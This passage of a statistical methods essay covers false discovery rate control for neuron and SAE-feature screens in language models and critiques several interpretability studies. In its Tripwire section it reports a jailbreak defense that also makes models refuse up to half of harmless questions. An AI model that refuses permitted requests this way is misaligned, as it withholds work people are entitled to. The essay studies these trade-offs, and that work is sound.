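Suppose a model has two layers of 10,000 neurons each. In layer A, 1,000 neurons have the property, with effects so strong that the screen finds them all. No neuron in layer B has it. The researcher runs BH once on all 20,000 p-values at q = 0.1. For a list of R neurons the threshold is 0.1R/20,000, and 19,000 null neurons can pass it by chance, so

R = 1,000 + 19,000 × 0.1R/20,000.

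This gives a list of about 1,105 neurons and a threshold of 0.0055. About 105 are false discoveries, which is 9.5% of the list and within the limit. About 50 of these are in layer A, where they make up 5% of the reported neurons. The other 55 are in layer B, where every reported neuron is a false discovery.

Running BH separately in each layer avoids this. Layer B then gives an empty list in 90% of studies. Layer A gives 1,099 neurons, of which 99 are false, and its threshold doubles to 0.011, which would help find weaker effects. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, call each group a family and cite Bradley Efron's argument that pooling families misses real effects where these are common and reports too many false effects where real ones are rare.

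Separate correction has its own weakness when there are many layers. If no neuron in the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B had the property and the layers were independent, at least one layer would give a non-empty list at q = 0.1 in 95% of studies. A researcher who describes only the layers with discoveries would then describe nothing but errors. Benjamini and Bogomolov's remedy is a hierarchical correction:

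1. In each of the F families, find the smallest BH-adjusted p-value, and keep the family if this is at most q.
2. Count the families kept, R.
3. Run BH again in each of them at the stricter level qR/F.

This limits the average false discovery proportion over the families kept. The proof resembles the one for BH. A family tested at level qR/F has an expected false discovery proportion of at most qR/F and counts for 1/R of the average, so it contributes at most q/F, and the F families together contribute at most q. The proof assumes that the families are independent, but Benjamini and Bogomolov extend it to positively dependent p-values.

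In the two-layer example, the procedure usually keeps only layer A and tests it at 0.05, which gives 1,047 neurons, 47 of them false. In the 10% of studies where it also keeps layer B, the false proportion is 9% in layer A and 100% in layer B. The false proportion, averaged over the kept layers in each study and then over all studies, is 9.5%.

The average proportion of false discoveries across families can differ greatly from the proportion in the combined list. In one of Benjamini and Bogomolov's examples, 36 families have one correct discovery each, and four families have ten discoveries each, half of them false. The average across families is 5%, but 26% of all the discoveries are false. A researcher who reports only a total for the whole network should therefore use pooled BH, but claims about particular layers need separate or hierarchical correction.

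A list can also be split by the direction of the effect, as when a two-sided screen reports neurons that are more active on harmful prompts and neurons that are less active. In *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,000 independent tests in which a quarter had negative effects and none had positive ones. With BH on two-sided p-values at q = 0.05, 4.0% of all discoveries were false on average, but the false discovery rate among the positive ones was 99.9%. Running BH separately on the positive and negative scores lowered that rate to 5.5%. But when no test had an effect, running BH separately raised the chance of at least one false discovery to 9%, which the hierarchical correction reduced to 5%.

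### Testing many properties on the same units

Researchers often test the same units for many properties, and pooling all the tests can make every property appear to have units that respond to it. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 SAE features for each of 50 concepts. Five concepts have 1,000 strongly responding features each, and the other 45 have none. Pooled BH at q = 0.1 reports about 5,550 feature-concept pairs, including about 11 false features for each of the 45 concepts that have none.

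The researcher can treat each concept as a family and first run BH across the 50 concepts, using the smallest adjusted p-value from each family. If this selects the five real concepts, the researcher then tests within each one at level 0.1 × 5/50 = 0.01, and each list has about 1,009 features, nine of them false.

A researcher who wants to describe what particular features respond to could also group the same tests into one family per feature. Benjamini and Bogomolov discuss a study that tested 448,293 genetic variants against 31,622 brain voxels, about 14 billion pairs. The original researchers treated each voxel as a family, but then drew brain maps for the variants they had selected. Benjamini and Bogomolov recommend one family per variant, because the conclusions were about variants.

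### Filtering before the test

Testing fewer units loosens the BH threshold, so it helps to remove units that are unlikely to pass. *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010) shows that the p-values stay valid if the filter is independent of the test statistic when the null hypothesis is true. The paper compares 12,625 genes between two groups of leukaemia patients. Removing the genes that varied least across all patients, regardless of group, increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Removing half of the genes at random cut the number of discoveries by about half, so the gain came from removing mostly genes without real differences.

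For permutation tests, a filter is safe if it uses only a unit's own activations and not the labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change such a filter's result, so the rank argument for permutation p-values still holds for the units that pass it.

One useful filter removes SAE features that rarely fire. If three quarters of the features fire on too few prompts to pass, as in the earlier example, removing them before BH makes the p-value threshold four times higher for a list of the same length. The researcher should choose the minimum number of firings in advance, because trying several and keeping the longest list is another form of selection. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to analysing gene activity, recommends excluding weakly expressed genes before the correction.

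A filter that uses the labels can invalidate the test. Suppose a researcher keeps a neuron only if its mean activation on either harmful or benign prompts is at least two standard errors above zero. A neuron whose true mean is zero under both labels passes this filter in 4.5% of studies. When it passes, the difference between its two sample means is usually large, and its two-sided p-value is 0.05 or less 35% of the time. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) states more generally that the correction is biased unless the filter removes null units equally often across the whole range of p-values.

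A filter that ignores the labels can still fail to be independent of the test if it combines information from several units. Bourgon and colleagues describe a filter that sorts samples into two clusters by their gene activity, then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If many genes differ strongly between the true groups, the clusters match those groups, so the filter selects genes by the same difference that the test measures.

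### Filtering after the test

Filtering the list after running BH can raise the share of false discoveries, even when the filter seems to favour the best neurons. Suppose a researcher screens 100,000 neurons. The difference in means has a standard error of 0.5 for 10,000 noisy neurons and 0.1 for the rest. A thousand of the quieter neurons have the property, each with a true difference of 0.5. BH at q = 0.05 reports about 1,006 neurons, of which 50 are false discoveries, including about five noisy neurons.

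A noisy neuron needs an observed difference of at least 1.6 to pass, while almost no quiet neuron reaches 1.0. If the researcher keeps only neurons with an observed difference above 1.0, about five remain, all false discoveries. Taking the top five by effect size gives the same result.

Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021), in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots*, studied this problem in genomics, where researchers often keep the significant genes with the largest differences. In their worst simulated case, the top-ranked gene was a false discovery 77% of the time. The problem was worst when null genes tended to be noisier, but it also occurred when noise was unrelated to whether a gene had an effect.

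Ebrahimpoor and Goeman also analysed blood samples from children with and without a bacterial infection. They drew six children from each group and treated genes that differed between the groups in the remaining children as real effects. They shuffled the values of all other genes to remove any effect. In one such sample, BH reported 546 genes, and the effect-size filter kept 420, of which 17% were false. They contrast this with an expected rate of 4.5%. The filter can explain only a little of that gap, because the 17% amounts to about 71 genes, which means at least 13% of the original 546 were already false.

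Filtering a list can raise its share of false discoveries by at most the factor by which the list shrinks. Here that factor is 546/420 = 1.3. In the gene example in *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019), BH selects 163 genes and requiring a minimum effect keeps 151 of them, a factor of only 1.08. Keeping only the top ten from a list of a thousand could raise the share by a factor of up to 100.

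Ranking by p-value avoids favouring noisy units. So does ranking by AUROC, which Zhao and colleagues used, if activations have no ties.

Removing duplicates is another filter that can go wrong. Suppose a list of 100 SAE features has 90 real ones that form ten groups of near-duplicates, and ten unrelated false ones. If the researcher keeps one feature from each group, ten of the remaining 20 are false. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, propose a version of BH that takes the filter into account, called Focused BH. It uses the largest threshold t for which

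mt / (number of units with p ≤ t that remain after filtering) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, the stricter threshold would leave the ten real groups and about one false feature, if the real effects are strong enough to pass it. In the example with noisy neurons, the ratio is about 10 at any threshold, so Focused BH would usually report nothing.

The researcher must choose the filter in advance. Katsevich and colleagues prove that the method controls the false discovery rate when the p-values are positively dependent and the filtered list never gets shorter as p-values fall or the unfiltered list grows. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman note that filters based on effect size do not meet the conditions of these proofs, so they tested such filters by simulation.

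A researcher who wants to choose the filter after seeing the results can use the confidence bounds described earlier, which hold for every subset at once. These bounds can be loose, though. For the 420 genes, the upper bound was 76%, while a median estimate from the same method was 12%. A newer approach, e-closure, produces several lists. According to de Heide, one of its developers, the researcher can pick any of them after seeing the data, and the limit on the false discovery rate will still hold. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) adds that the researcher can also switch to controlling the family-wise error rate at that stage if the effects are stronger than expected.

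### Why the selected effects look too large

A unit makes the list only if its observed effect is large enough, and chance helps some units over the threshold. The observed effects of the selected units are therefore too high on average. In the running example with 200 prompts of each kind, a neuron passes if its observed difference is at least 0.338 standard deviations. The table shows what happens to neurons with various true differences:

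| True difference | Chance of passing | Average observed difference among those that pass | Ordinary 95% intervals that miss the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.36 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.38 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 0.44 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 99.6% | 0.60 | 5% |

Strong effects are almost unaffected, while an effect of 0.2 appears nearly twice its true size.

The simplest remedy is to select neurons on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Chance differences in the first set do not recur in the second, so the new estimates are unbiased. However, the screen has less power because it uses fewer prompts. In the running example, halving the prompts cut the share of real effects found from 73% to 18%. The held-out prompts must be independent of the others, so paraphrases of the same prompt belong in the same set.

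With wider confidence intervals, the researcher can use all the prompts both to select neurons and to estimate their effects. In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli defined the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value, counted as zero if no intervals are reported. To keep this rate at or below q for R neurons selected by BH, the researcher gives each one an interval with confidence 1 − Rq/m instead of 1 − q. For the list of 7,700 neurons from Qwen2.5-7B, this means 99.96% intervals. A neuron with an observed difference of 0.5 then has an interval from 0.14 to 0.86 instead of from 0.30 to 0.70. These intervals account for the selection but are still centred on the inflated estimates, so held-out prompts are better for measuring effect sizes.

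In neuroscience, circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data for selection and measurement. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned against it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after a treatment. If the researcher groups them by their rate before the treatment, the low group's rate seems to rise and the high group's rate seems to fall. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron with an unusually low first measurement will usually be closer to its own average the next time.

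The debate also concerned correlations between brain activity and behaviour that seemed too high to be true. *The Failure of Blobology* describes a correlation between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room. With 16 people and 10,000 independent voxels unrelated to behaviour, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.8.

### A search over 1,089 locations

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) measured how much selection inflates results in a language model. Robbani looked for where in Mistral-7B the representations of demographic groups reflect how those groups answer surveys. For each pair of groups, such as Asian Hindus and white Protestants, Robbani computed the distance between their real survey answers and the distance between the model's activations on prompts describing them. A location's score is the rank correlation between the two sets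 of distances. Robbani scored 1,089 locations, including 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention sublayer.

Robbani ran a maximum-score test, comparing the best head's score with the highest score in each of 2,000 shuffles of the group labels. The 95th percentile of these shuffled maxima ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six types of group. The best head's score exceeded it for every type, with p-values from below 0.0005 to 0.0155, and all six results remain significant at the 0.05 level after Holm's correction.

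The test shows that the best scores are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they are still too high as estimates. Robbani therefore re-estimated them in two ways. The first was to choose the head using three prompt templates and score it on a fourth. The second was to choose the head using half of the groups, score it on the other half, and take the median over 200 random splits.

| Groups defined by | Selected maximum | Held-out template | Held-out groups |
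|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The score for race and religion falls by more than half on held-out groups. Holding out a template is a weaker check, because the groups and their survey answers stay the same. If a head matches the survey by chance for these groups, it will probably match again when the prompt is reworded. Holding out groups removes that chance match, but using only half of the groups to choose a head may lead to a worse choice than using all of them.

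The splits also show how uncertain the choice of head is. For religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, no head was chosen in more than 22 splits.

Robbani noticed that head 16 was repeatedly among the top ten and tested it on all six types, where it scored between 0.33 and 0.67. The study reports that the head passes a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads on all six, using 1,000 shuffles. But if 1 is added to both counts when calculating a p-value, the smallest possible value is 1/1,001, which exceeds 1 when multiplied by 1,024. The result therefore seems to depend on p-values of zero. The head fails the maximum-score test for race and religion, since 0.33 is below the lowest of the six 95th percentiles.

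## What has the method found in language models?

In many comparisons between types of prompts, such as harmful and ordinary requests, most of a language model's neurons activate differently. BH then selects too many neurons to be useful, so researchers keep only a fixed number or percentage of them. Few studies appear to combine permutation p-values with BH to screen individual neurons, and the main large-scale example of BH uses Welch's t-test instead.

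### Tripwire's safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues used BH to look for neurons that signal a harmful request. Besides the 200 harmful requests and 200 ordinary instructions, they recorded activations on 200 exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A neuron had to pass three filters:

1. **Direction.** Its mean activation is higher on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions.
2. **Significance.** BH, run on Welch p-values for all neurons in all layers at q = 0.05, reports it.
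3. **Specificity.** The ratio ρ = (μ_u − μ_s)/(μ_h − μ_s) is at most 0.5, where μ_h, μ_s and μ_u are its mean activations on harmful requests, ordinary instructions and exam questions.

The ratio ρ is 0 if the neuron is as active on exam questions as on ordinary instructions, and 1 if it is as active on exam questions as on harmful requests. The third filter is meant to remove neurons that matter for general tasks. Zhao and colleagues then ranked the remaining neurons by AUROC and kept the top 1,000 or 2,500. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle and upper layers, and almost none were in the early layers.

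The defense fixes each selected neuron at its mean activation on harmful requests, which triggers a refusal. It can stay on all the time, or a classifier can switch it on only for requests it labels harmful. With the classifier and 2,500 neurons, the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 24.1% to 2.0%. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to open-ended questions, barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.36. With the defense always on, the attack success rate was similar (1.7%), but the MT-Bench score was 5.87, so most of the preserved quality is due to the classifier.

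### The comparison with probes

Zhao and colleagues compared their selection with an earlier method that uses a probe, a linear classifier trained to tell harmful from benign prompts using all the activations in a layer. The earlier method selects neurons with unusually large weights in the probe. The intervention was always on in this comparison. Over-refusal is the share of harmless MT-Bench questions that the model refused.

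| Model | Selection | Neurons | Attack success | MT-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0 | 43.0% | 4.94 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Tripwire | 1,001 | 6.3% | 4.70 | 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Tripwire | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0 | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
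| Llama-3.1-8B | Tripwire | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tripwire | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0 | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tripwire | 1,000 | 5.3% | 7.02 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tripwire | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

Probes are likely to select neurons poorly because a layer has tens of thousands of neurons and the probe has only 400 training prompts. Many different sets of weights therefore separate the prompts equally well, so a large weight is weak evidence about the neuron itself. Computing an AUROC for each neuron separately avoids this problem.

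Zhao and colleagues conclude that controlling false discoveries and specificity produced the better balance of safety and quality. But the probe lists are longer, and longer lists lowered the MT-Bench score for both methods in every model. A looser probe threshold, which selected between 7,568 and 17,234 neurons, lowered the scores further, to between 3.15 and 3.88. On Llama-2-7B, where the two methods' lists are closest in length (3,589 and 2,503 neurons), the MT-Bench scores are almost equal, and Tripwire blocks more attacks but refuses more harmless requests. A fairer test would take the same number of neurons from each ranking.

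### Did BH affect the final list?

Zhao and colleagues use a fixed budget because the harmful and benign prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron. BH therefore removes few neurons, and those would rank too low to make the final list anyway.

Suppose only half of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B passed BH. The p-value threshold would be 0.025, and a neuron would pass with an observed difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. If the observed differences are normally distributed around zero, the 2,500th highest is about 0.94 standard deviations. A difference that large corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, which would pass even the Bonferroni correction. Leaving out BH would therefore change the final list only if the specificity filter had removed nearly all of the highest-ranked neurons.

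The direction filter also changes little, because neurons less active on harmful requests usually have an AUROC below 0.5. The specificity filter and the budget are the steps that could have shaped the list. The comparison with probes replaces the whole procedure, so its results can't be credited to BH.

The paper's title calls the selected neurons "statistically certified". BH alone does not justify this, because its limit on the false discovery rate does not necessarily apply after the list is filtered and ranked. If BH reported 530,000 neurons, a false discovery rate of 5% would allow about 26,500 false discoveries, more than ten times the 2,500 neurons in the final list. The high AUROCs are better evidence, because 0.75 is more than eight standard deviations above the average for a neuron unrelated to the label. Probably none of the 2,500 neurons were selected by chance.

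The evidence that the neurons are specific to harm is weaker. The ratio ρ is estimated from 200 prompts of each kind, and the filter does not account for sampling error. Suppose a neuron's mean is one standard deviation higher on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions, and its true ρ is 0.6. Its estimated ρ would still fall below the limit of 0.5 about 13% of the time, and the neuron would pass the filter.

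The limit also sets no minimum for ρ, so a neuron with ρ = −3 passes even though its activation differs greatly between exam questions and ordinary instructions. Fixing that neuron at its mean activation on harmful prompts would change its activation four times as much on exam questions as on ordinary instructions. The certification therefore reasonably supports the claim that the neurons distinguish these two collections of prompts, but not that they are specific to harm.

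### Personality neurons

Other contrasts also change a large share of neurons. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, compared prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona high in a personality trait with prompts that ask for the opposite. They measured each neuron's difference in standard deviations, in the first layer where the two kinds of prompt clearly separated. The table shows the share of neurons in that layer with a difference above 0.8, in either direction:

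| Trait | Llama-3-8B, layer 12 | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Neuroticism | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| Extraversion | 28.8% | 42.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Agreeableness | 21.4% | 36.4% |

The study's 1,000 prompts for each direction of a trait are not independent, because each prompt joins a question to one of only 80 persona descriptions. Each description therefore appears in about 12 prompts. If a neuron's activation depended only on the description, the effective sample size would be 80 for each direction, and a difference of 0.8 would be about 5 standard errors instead of 18. Chance would still produce such a difference in only about one neuron in a million, so it can't explain the thousands of neurons found in one layer. The small number of descriptions matters more for interpretation, because the neurons may respond to wording that the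 descriptions share.

Zheng and colleagues did not compute p-values, but we can estimate what share of neurons BH would have reported. For openness in Llama-3-8B, they report that 59.9% of neurons differ by more than 0.5 standard deviations, 40.5% by more than 0.8 and 30.4% by more than 1. These shares fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.96. At q = 0.05, BH would report about 93% of the layer's neurons if all the prompts were independent, and about 73% if the effective sample were 80 prompts of each kind.

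They instead kept neurons that met an effect-size threshold and ranked in the top 0.5% by raw difference in means. That percentage is 72 neurons per layer in Llama-3-8B and 95 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the final lists average 72 and 92 neurons per layer. The effect-size threshold removed almost nothing, so the fixed percentage determined the length of the lists, as the budget did in Tripwire.

Adjusting about 1,400 neurons gave Llama-3-8B an average personality score of 9.11 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that changed about 21,000. The smaller intervention reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems less, but Zheng and colleagues measured that reduction at a weaker setting, where the personality score was only 8.02. Selecting 3% of neurons instead of 0.5% at the same strength raised the score only from 8.59 to 8.68 and lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78.

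### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Medium that distinguish Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* from an imitation written by GPT-4. The paper uses Welch's test and describes a Bonferroni correction for all 98,304 neurons, with a threshold of about 10⁻⁸. With 156 segments of Melville and 153 of the imitation, a neuron's activation must differ between the texts by about 0.67 standard deviations to pass. But the main result uses an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, at which 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers distinguish the texts.

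About 1,600 neurons would pass that threshold by chance if the segments were independent, but they aren't, because each set comes from a single text and neighbouring segments overlap. The stated segment length of 512 tokens and overlap of 128 should give about 50 segments from a 14,000-word story, not 156, so the real overlap may have been much larger. The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent, with a maximum of 1.4 standard deviations in the paper's text but a neuron at 3.12 in a table. Switching off 50 of the neurons raised the score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997, although most of the top neurons were more active on Melville's text.

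*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies Holm's method to Welch tests of 24,576 SAE features in GPT-2 Small to find features that differ between failures and successes on a language task. The paper uses Holm rather than BH because a person then compares each significant feature with a published description, and a false discovery would waste that person's effort or mislead them. Holm's limit also covers the 20 features with the largest effect sizes, which the study lists separately.

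### Grammar neurons and a chi-squared test

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help predict whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each sentence, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the prediction and kept the top 5% in each layer. They then took the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech, which left 6,623 candidates out of 458,752 neurons.

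A chi-squared test compared how often each candidate appeared for the four parts of speech with the number expected from the dataset:

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i,

where O_i is the observed count for part of speech i and E_i is the expected count. Saki Norouzi and colleagues kept the 5,228 candidates with p < 0.05 and do not mention a correction for multiple tests. About 331 of 6,623 null neurons would pass by chance, which is 6.3% of the list. By that estimate BH would have shortened the list only slightly.

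The estimate is unreliable, however, because the researchers chose the candidates by their counts for each part of speech and then tested those same counts. A neuron that by chance appeared unusually often for verbs was more likely both to become a candidate and to pass the test.

The choice of test has the opposite effect. The formula ignores the sentences in which a neuron was not among the top 5%. A test that includes them gives a statistic larger by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of sentences in which the neuron was among the top 5%. For a neuron that appeared in half of the sentences, including the rest doubles the statistic. This explains why Saki Norouzi and colleagues found that their test kept fewer neurons than the alternative.

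Switching off all 5,228 neurons changed the next word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for grammar, but it does not show that the chi-squared test improved the selection. The random neurons had not passed the first selection by contribution, so that step could explain the whole difference. Classifiers that predicted the part of speech from the candidate neurons were about equally accurate before and after the test removed 1,395 of them.

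### Fixed percentages and top-ranked lists

Some studies select neurons without using p-values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons whose activations in one or more languages differ from those in the others. For each pair of languages, it measures the area shared by the two distributions of a neuron's activations, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For each neuron, it then splits seven languages into the two groups that overlap least, and selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest overlap between groups.

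Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons doesn't control any error rate, so evidence that the selection is sound has to come from a later test. The paper replaces each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measures how much worse the model predicts held-out text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this harmed prediction in the target language about five times as much per neuron as when neurons were selected by an older method based on how often they are active. As the percentage increased, the selected neurons' effects became less specific to the target languages, which suggests that the ranking is informative but doesn't provide a natural cutoff.

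*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks neurons by how consistently they activate more strongly on sentences about a concept than on other sentences, and keeps the top-ranked ones. For each of three languages, *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) selects the 100 SAE features whose firing rates rise most from literal to slang uses of words. The strongest English feature fires on 59.9% of slang examples and 7.8% of literal ones.

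Repeating the selection in three languages gives some protection against chance. At least ten features appear on all three lists for one layer. Even if only 5,000 features ever fired, three unrelated lists of 100 would share 0.04 features on average. The overlap doesn't rule out a confounder present in all three languages, such as a difference in sentence style.

### BH for groups of neurons

Interpretability researchers have used BH on groups of neurons for longer. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues divided the neurons of image classifiers into clusters, using either the weights between neurons or the correlations between their activations. They switched off each cluster and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

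Nineteen random groups are too few to single out one cluster among many, so Hod and colleagues combined the ranks of all the clusters in a network. They expressed each cluster's rank among the random groups as a fraction p and averaged −log p over the clusters. This average is about 0.98 if the clusters are no more important than random groups, and it was 2.54 in one analysis of the VGG-16 network. They applied BH at 0.05 across 80 combinations of network, clustering method and measure. The clusters were often unusually important for accuracy, but there was little sign that they were specific to particular classes of image. The significant results apply to whole networks, so they don't identify which clusters differ from random groups.

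*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares the neurons selected for each of 72 concept labels with five random sets. A rank among six sets can't give a p-value below 1/6, so the test for each label uses a formula for how much a new random set is likely to differ from the first five. Without a correction, 43 labels are significant, and BH keeps 42 of them. Each test measures how intervening on a whole set of neurons affects the model, so BH doesn't limit the share of false discoveries among the individual neurons here.

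Other studies apply BH to tests on layers. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) corrects across layers or time lags, and counts each random seed as a single observation. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BH and Bonferroni disagree on only 4 of 144 tests of interventions on groups of layers. One of the four has p = 0.051, but BH at q = 0.05 cannot count a result as significant if its p-value is above 0.05.

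### How common is the combination?

The studies use many combinations of test and correction:

| Study | What it tests | Source of p-values | Correction or cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Every MLP neuron | Welch's test | BH, then a fixed budget |
| Guo and colleagues | SAE features, within each task | Feature-importance test | BH |
| Enkhbayar | Every MLP neuron | Welch's test | Bonferroni, but main count uncorrected |
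| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | SAE features | Welch's test | Holm |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Preselected neurons | Chi-squared test | p < 0.05 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Neurons in selected layers | None | Effect size and top 0.5% |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Every MLP neuron | None | Lowest 1% of overlaps |
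| Hod and colleagues | Clusters, combined by network | Random groups | BH |

None of them applies BH to permutation p-values for individual neurons or SAE features. The closest is the screen of SAE features for protein sequences, which applied BH to p-values from a normal approximation instead of from actual shuffles. In late 2025, Enkhbayar wrote that none of the usual ways to validate SAE features controlled the false discovery rate, and used knockoffs instead.

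The exact combination of permutation p-values and BH is easier to find outside language models. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) uses it to test the components of a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, with 100 shuffles, the added 1 and BH at 0.05. With so few shuffles, BH can report one component alone only if the analysis tests at most five. The brain-imaging study *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* also uses the combination, but to save time it tunes one model setting on the real labels and reuses it for every shuffle. This favors the real score and makes the p-values somewhat too small.

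Permutation tests are fast enough to use for simple scores. Zhao and colleagues needed 79 to 92 seconds to select neurons in each model, and recomputing a difference in means for 1,000 shuffles would add only seconds. Permutation p-values would probably not have changed their final list, because its neurons are far above chance. These p-values would matter more for closely matched prompts, where fewer neurons differ, and for SAE features that rarely fire, where Welch's formula is least reliable.

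## What does a neuron on the list actually show?

A researcher who reports a "harm neuron" could be making any of four claims:

1. On prompts like these, the neuron's activation is associated with the harmful label.
2. Training produced that association.
3. The neuron represents harm, rather than something that often accompanies it.
4. The neuron affects the model's answers.

Shuffling the labels and applying BH supports only the claim that a neuron's activation is associated with the label. It does not show where the association came from, what the neuron responds to, or whether the model uses it. Claims about these go beyond what the test measured, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a mismatch between the claim and the estimand (the quantity a study measures). More prompts or a lower q make the association more certain but do not reduce this mismatch.

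For some purposes an association is enough. A monitor can flag harmful prompts by reading a neuron's activation if that activation separates them from harmless ones, whatever the reason. But a researcher who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour also needs evidence that the neuron helps cause it.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so training can't explain anything that a screen finds in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, an early transformer language model. It averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately omitted the correction for multiple tests, as the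 2009 salmon study had. According to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not survive BH.

A classifier trained on the same random layers also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove such results, because a random network still carries information about its input. The words "wonderful" and "terrible" have different random vectors, so a random neuron responds to them differently. If "terrible" is more common in negative reviews, the neuron's average activation differs between negative and positive reviews in general, not only in the sample. The null hypothesis is therefore false for this neuron, and reporting it is not a false discovery. Testing on more reviews makes the neuron more likely to pass BH.

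To test whether training matters, the researcher can keep the labels and randomise the network instead. The formula for p stays the same, but scores from B networks with new random weights replace the scores from shuffled labels. The null hypothesis is now that the trained network's score is typical of a random network of the same design.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to linear probes with B = 100, so no p-value could be lower than 1/101, or 0.0099. The results differed between three tasks:

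- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing on 1,000 sentences. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes that labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on were most accurate in BERT's middle layers. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
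- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

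A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. The paper gives this caution for parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training adds to that, so choosing what to randomise matters as much as choosing what to shuffle. Randomising everything tests the effect of all training. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings, as in the test on places, isolates what the trained layers contribute.

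A hundred random networks are enough for a few tests but not for a neuron screen. Even across BERT's 12 layers, BH at q = 0.05 would report either no layers or at least three. A screen of Qwen2.5-7B would need as many random networks as it needs shuffles, up to 21 million. A particular neuron also has no natural match in a random network, since neuron 500 there has nothing to do with neuron 500 in the trained one. A practical alternative is to test one summary of the whole network, such as its highest AUROC, against the same summary in each random network. Nineteen random networks are then enough at the 0.05 level, but the result would not show that any particular neuron stands out.

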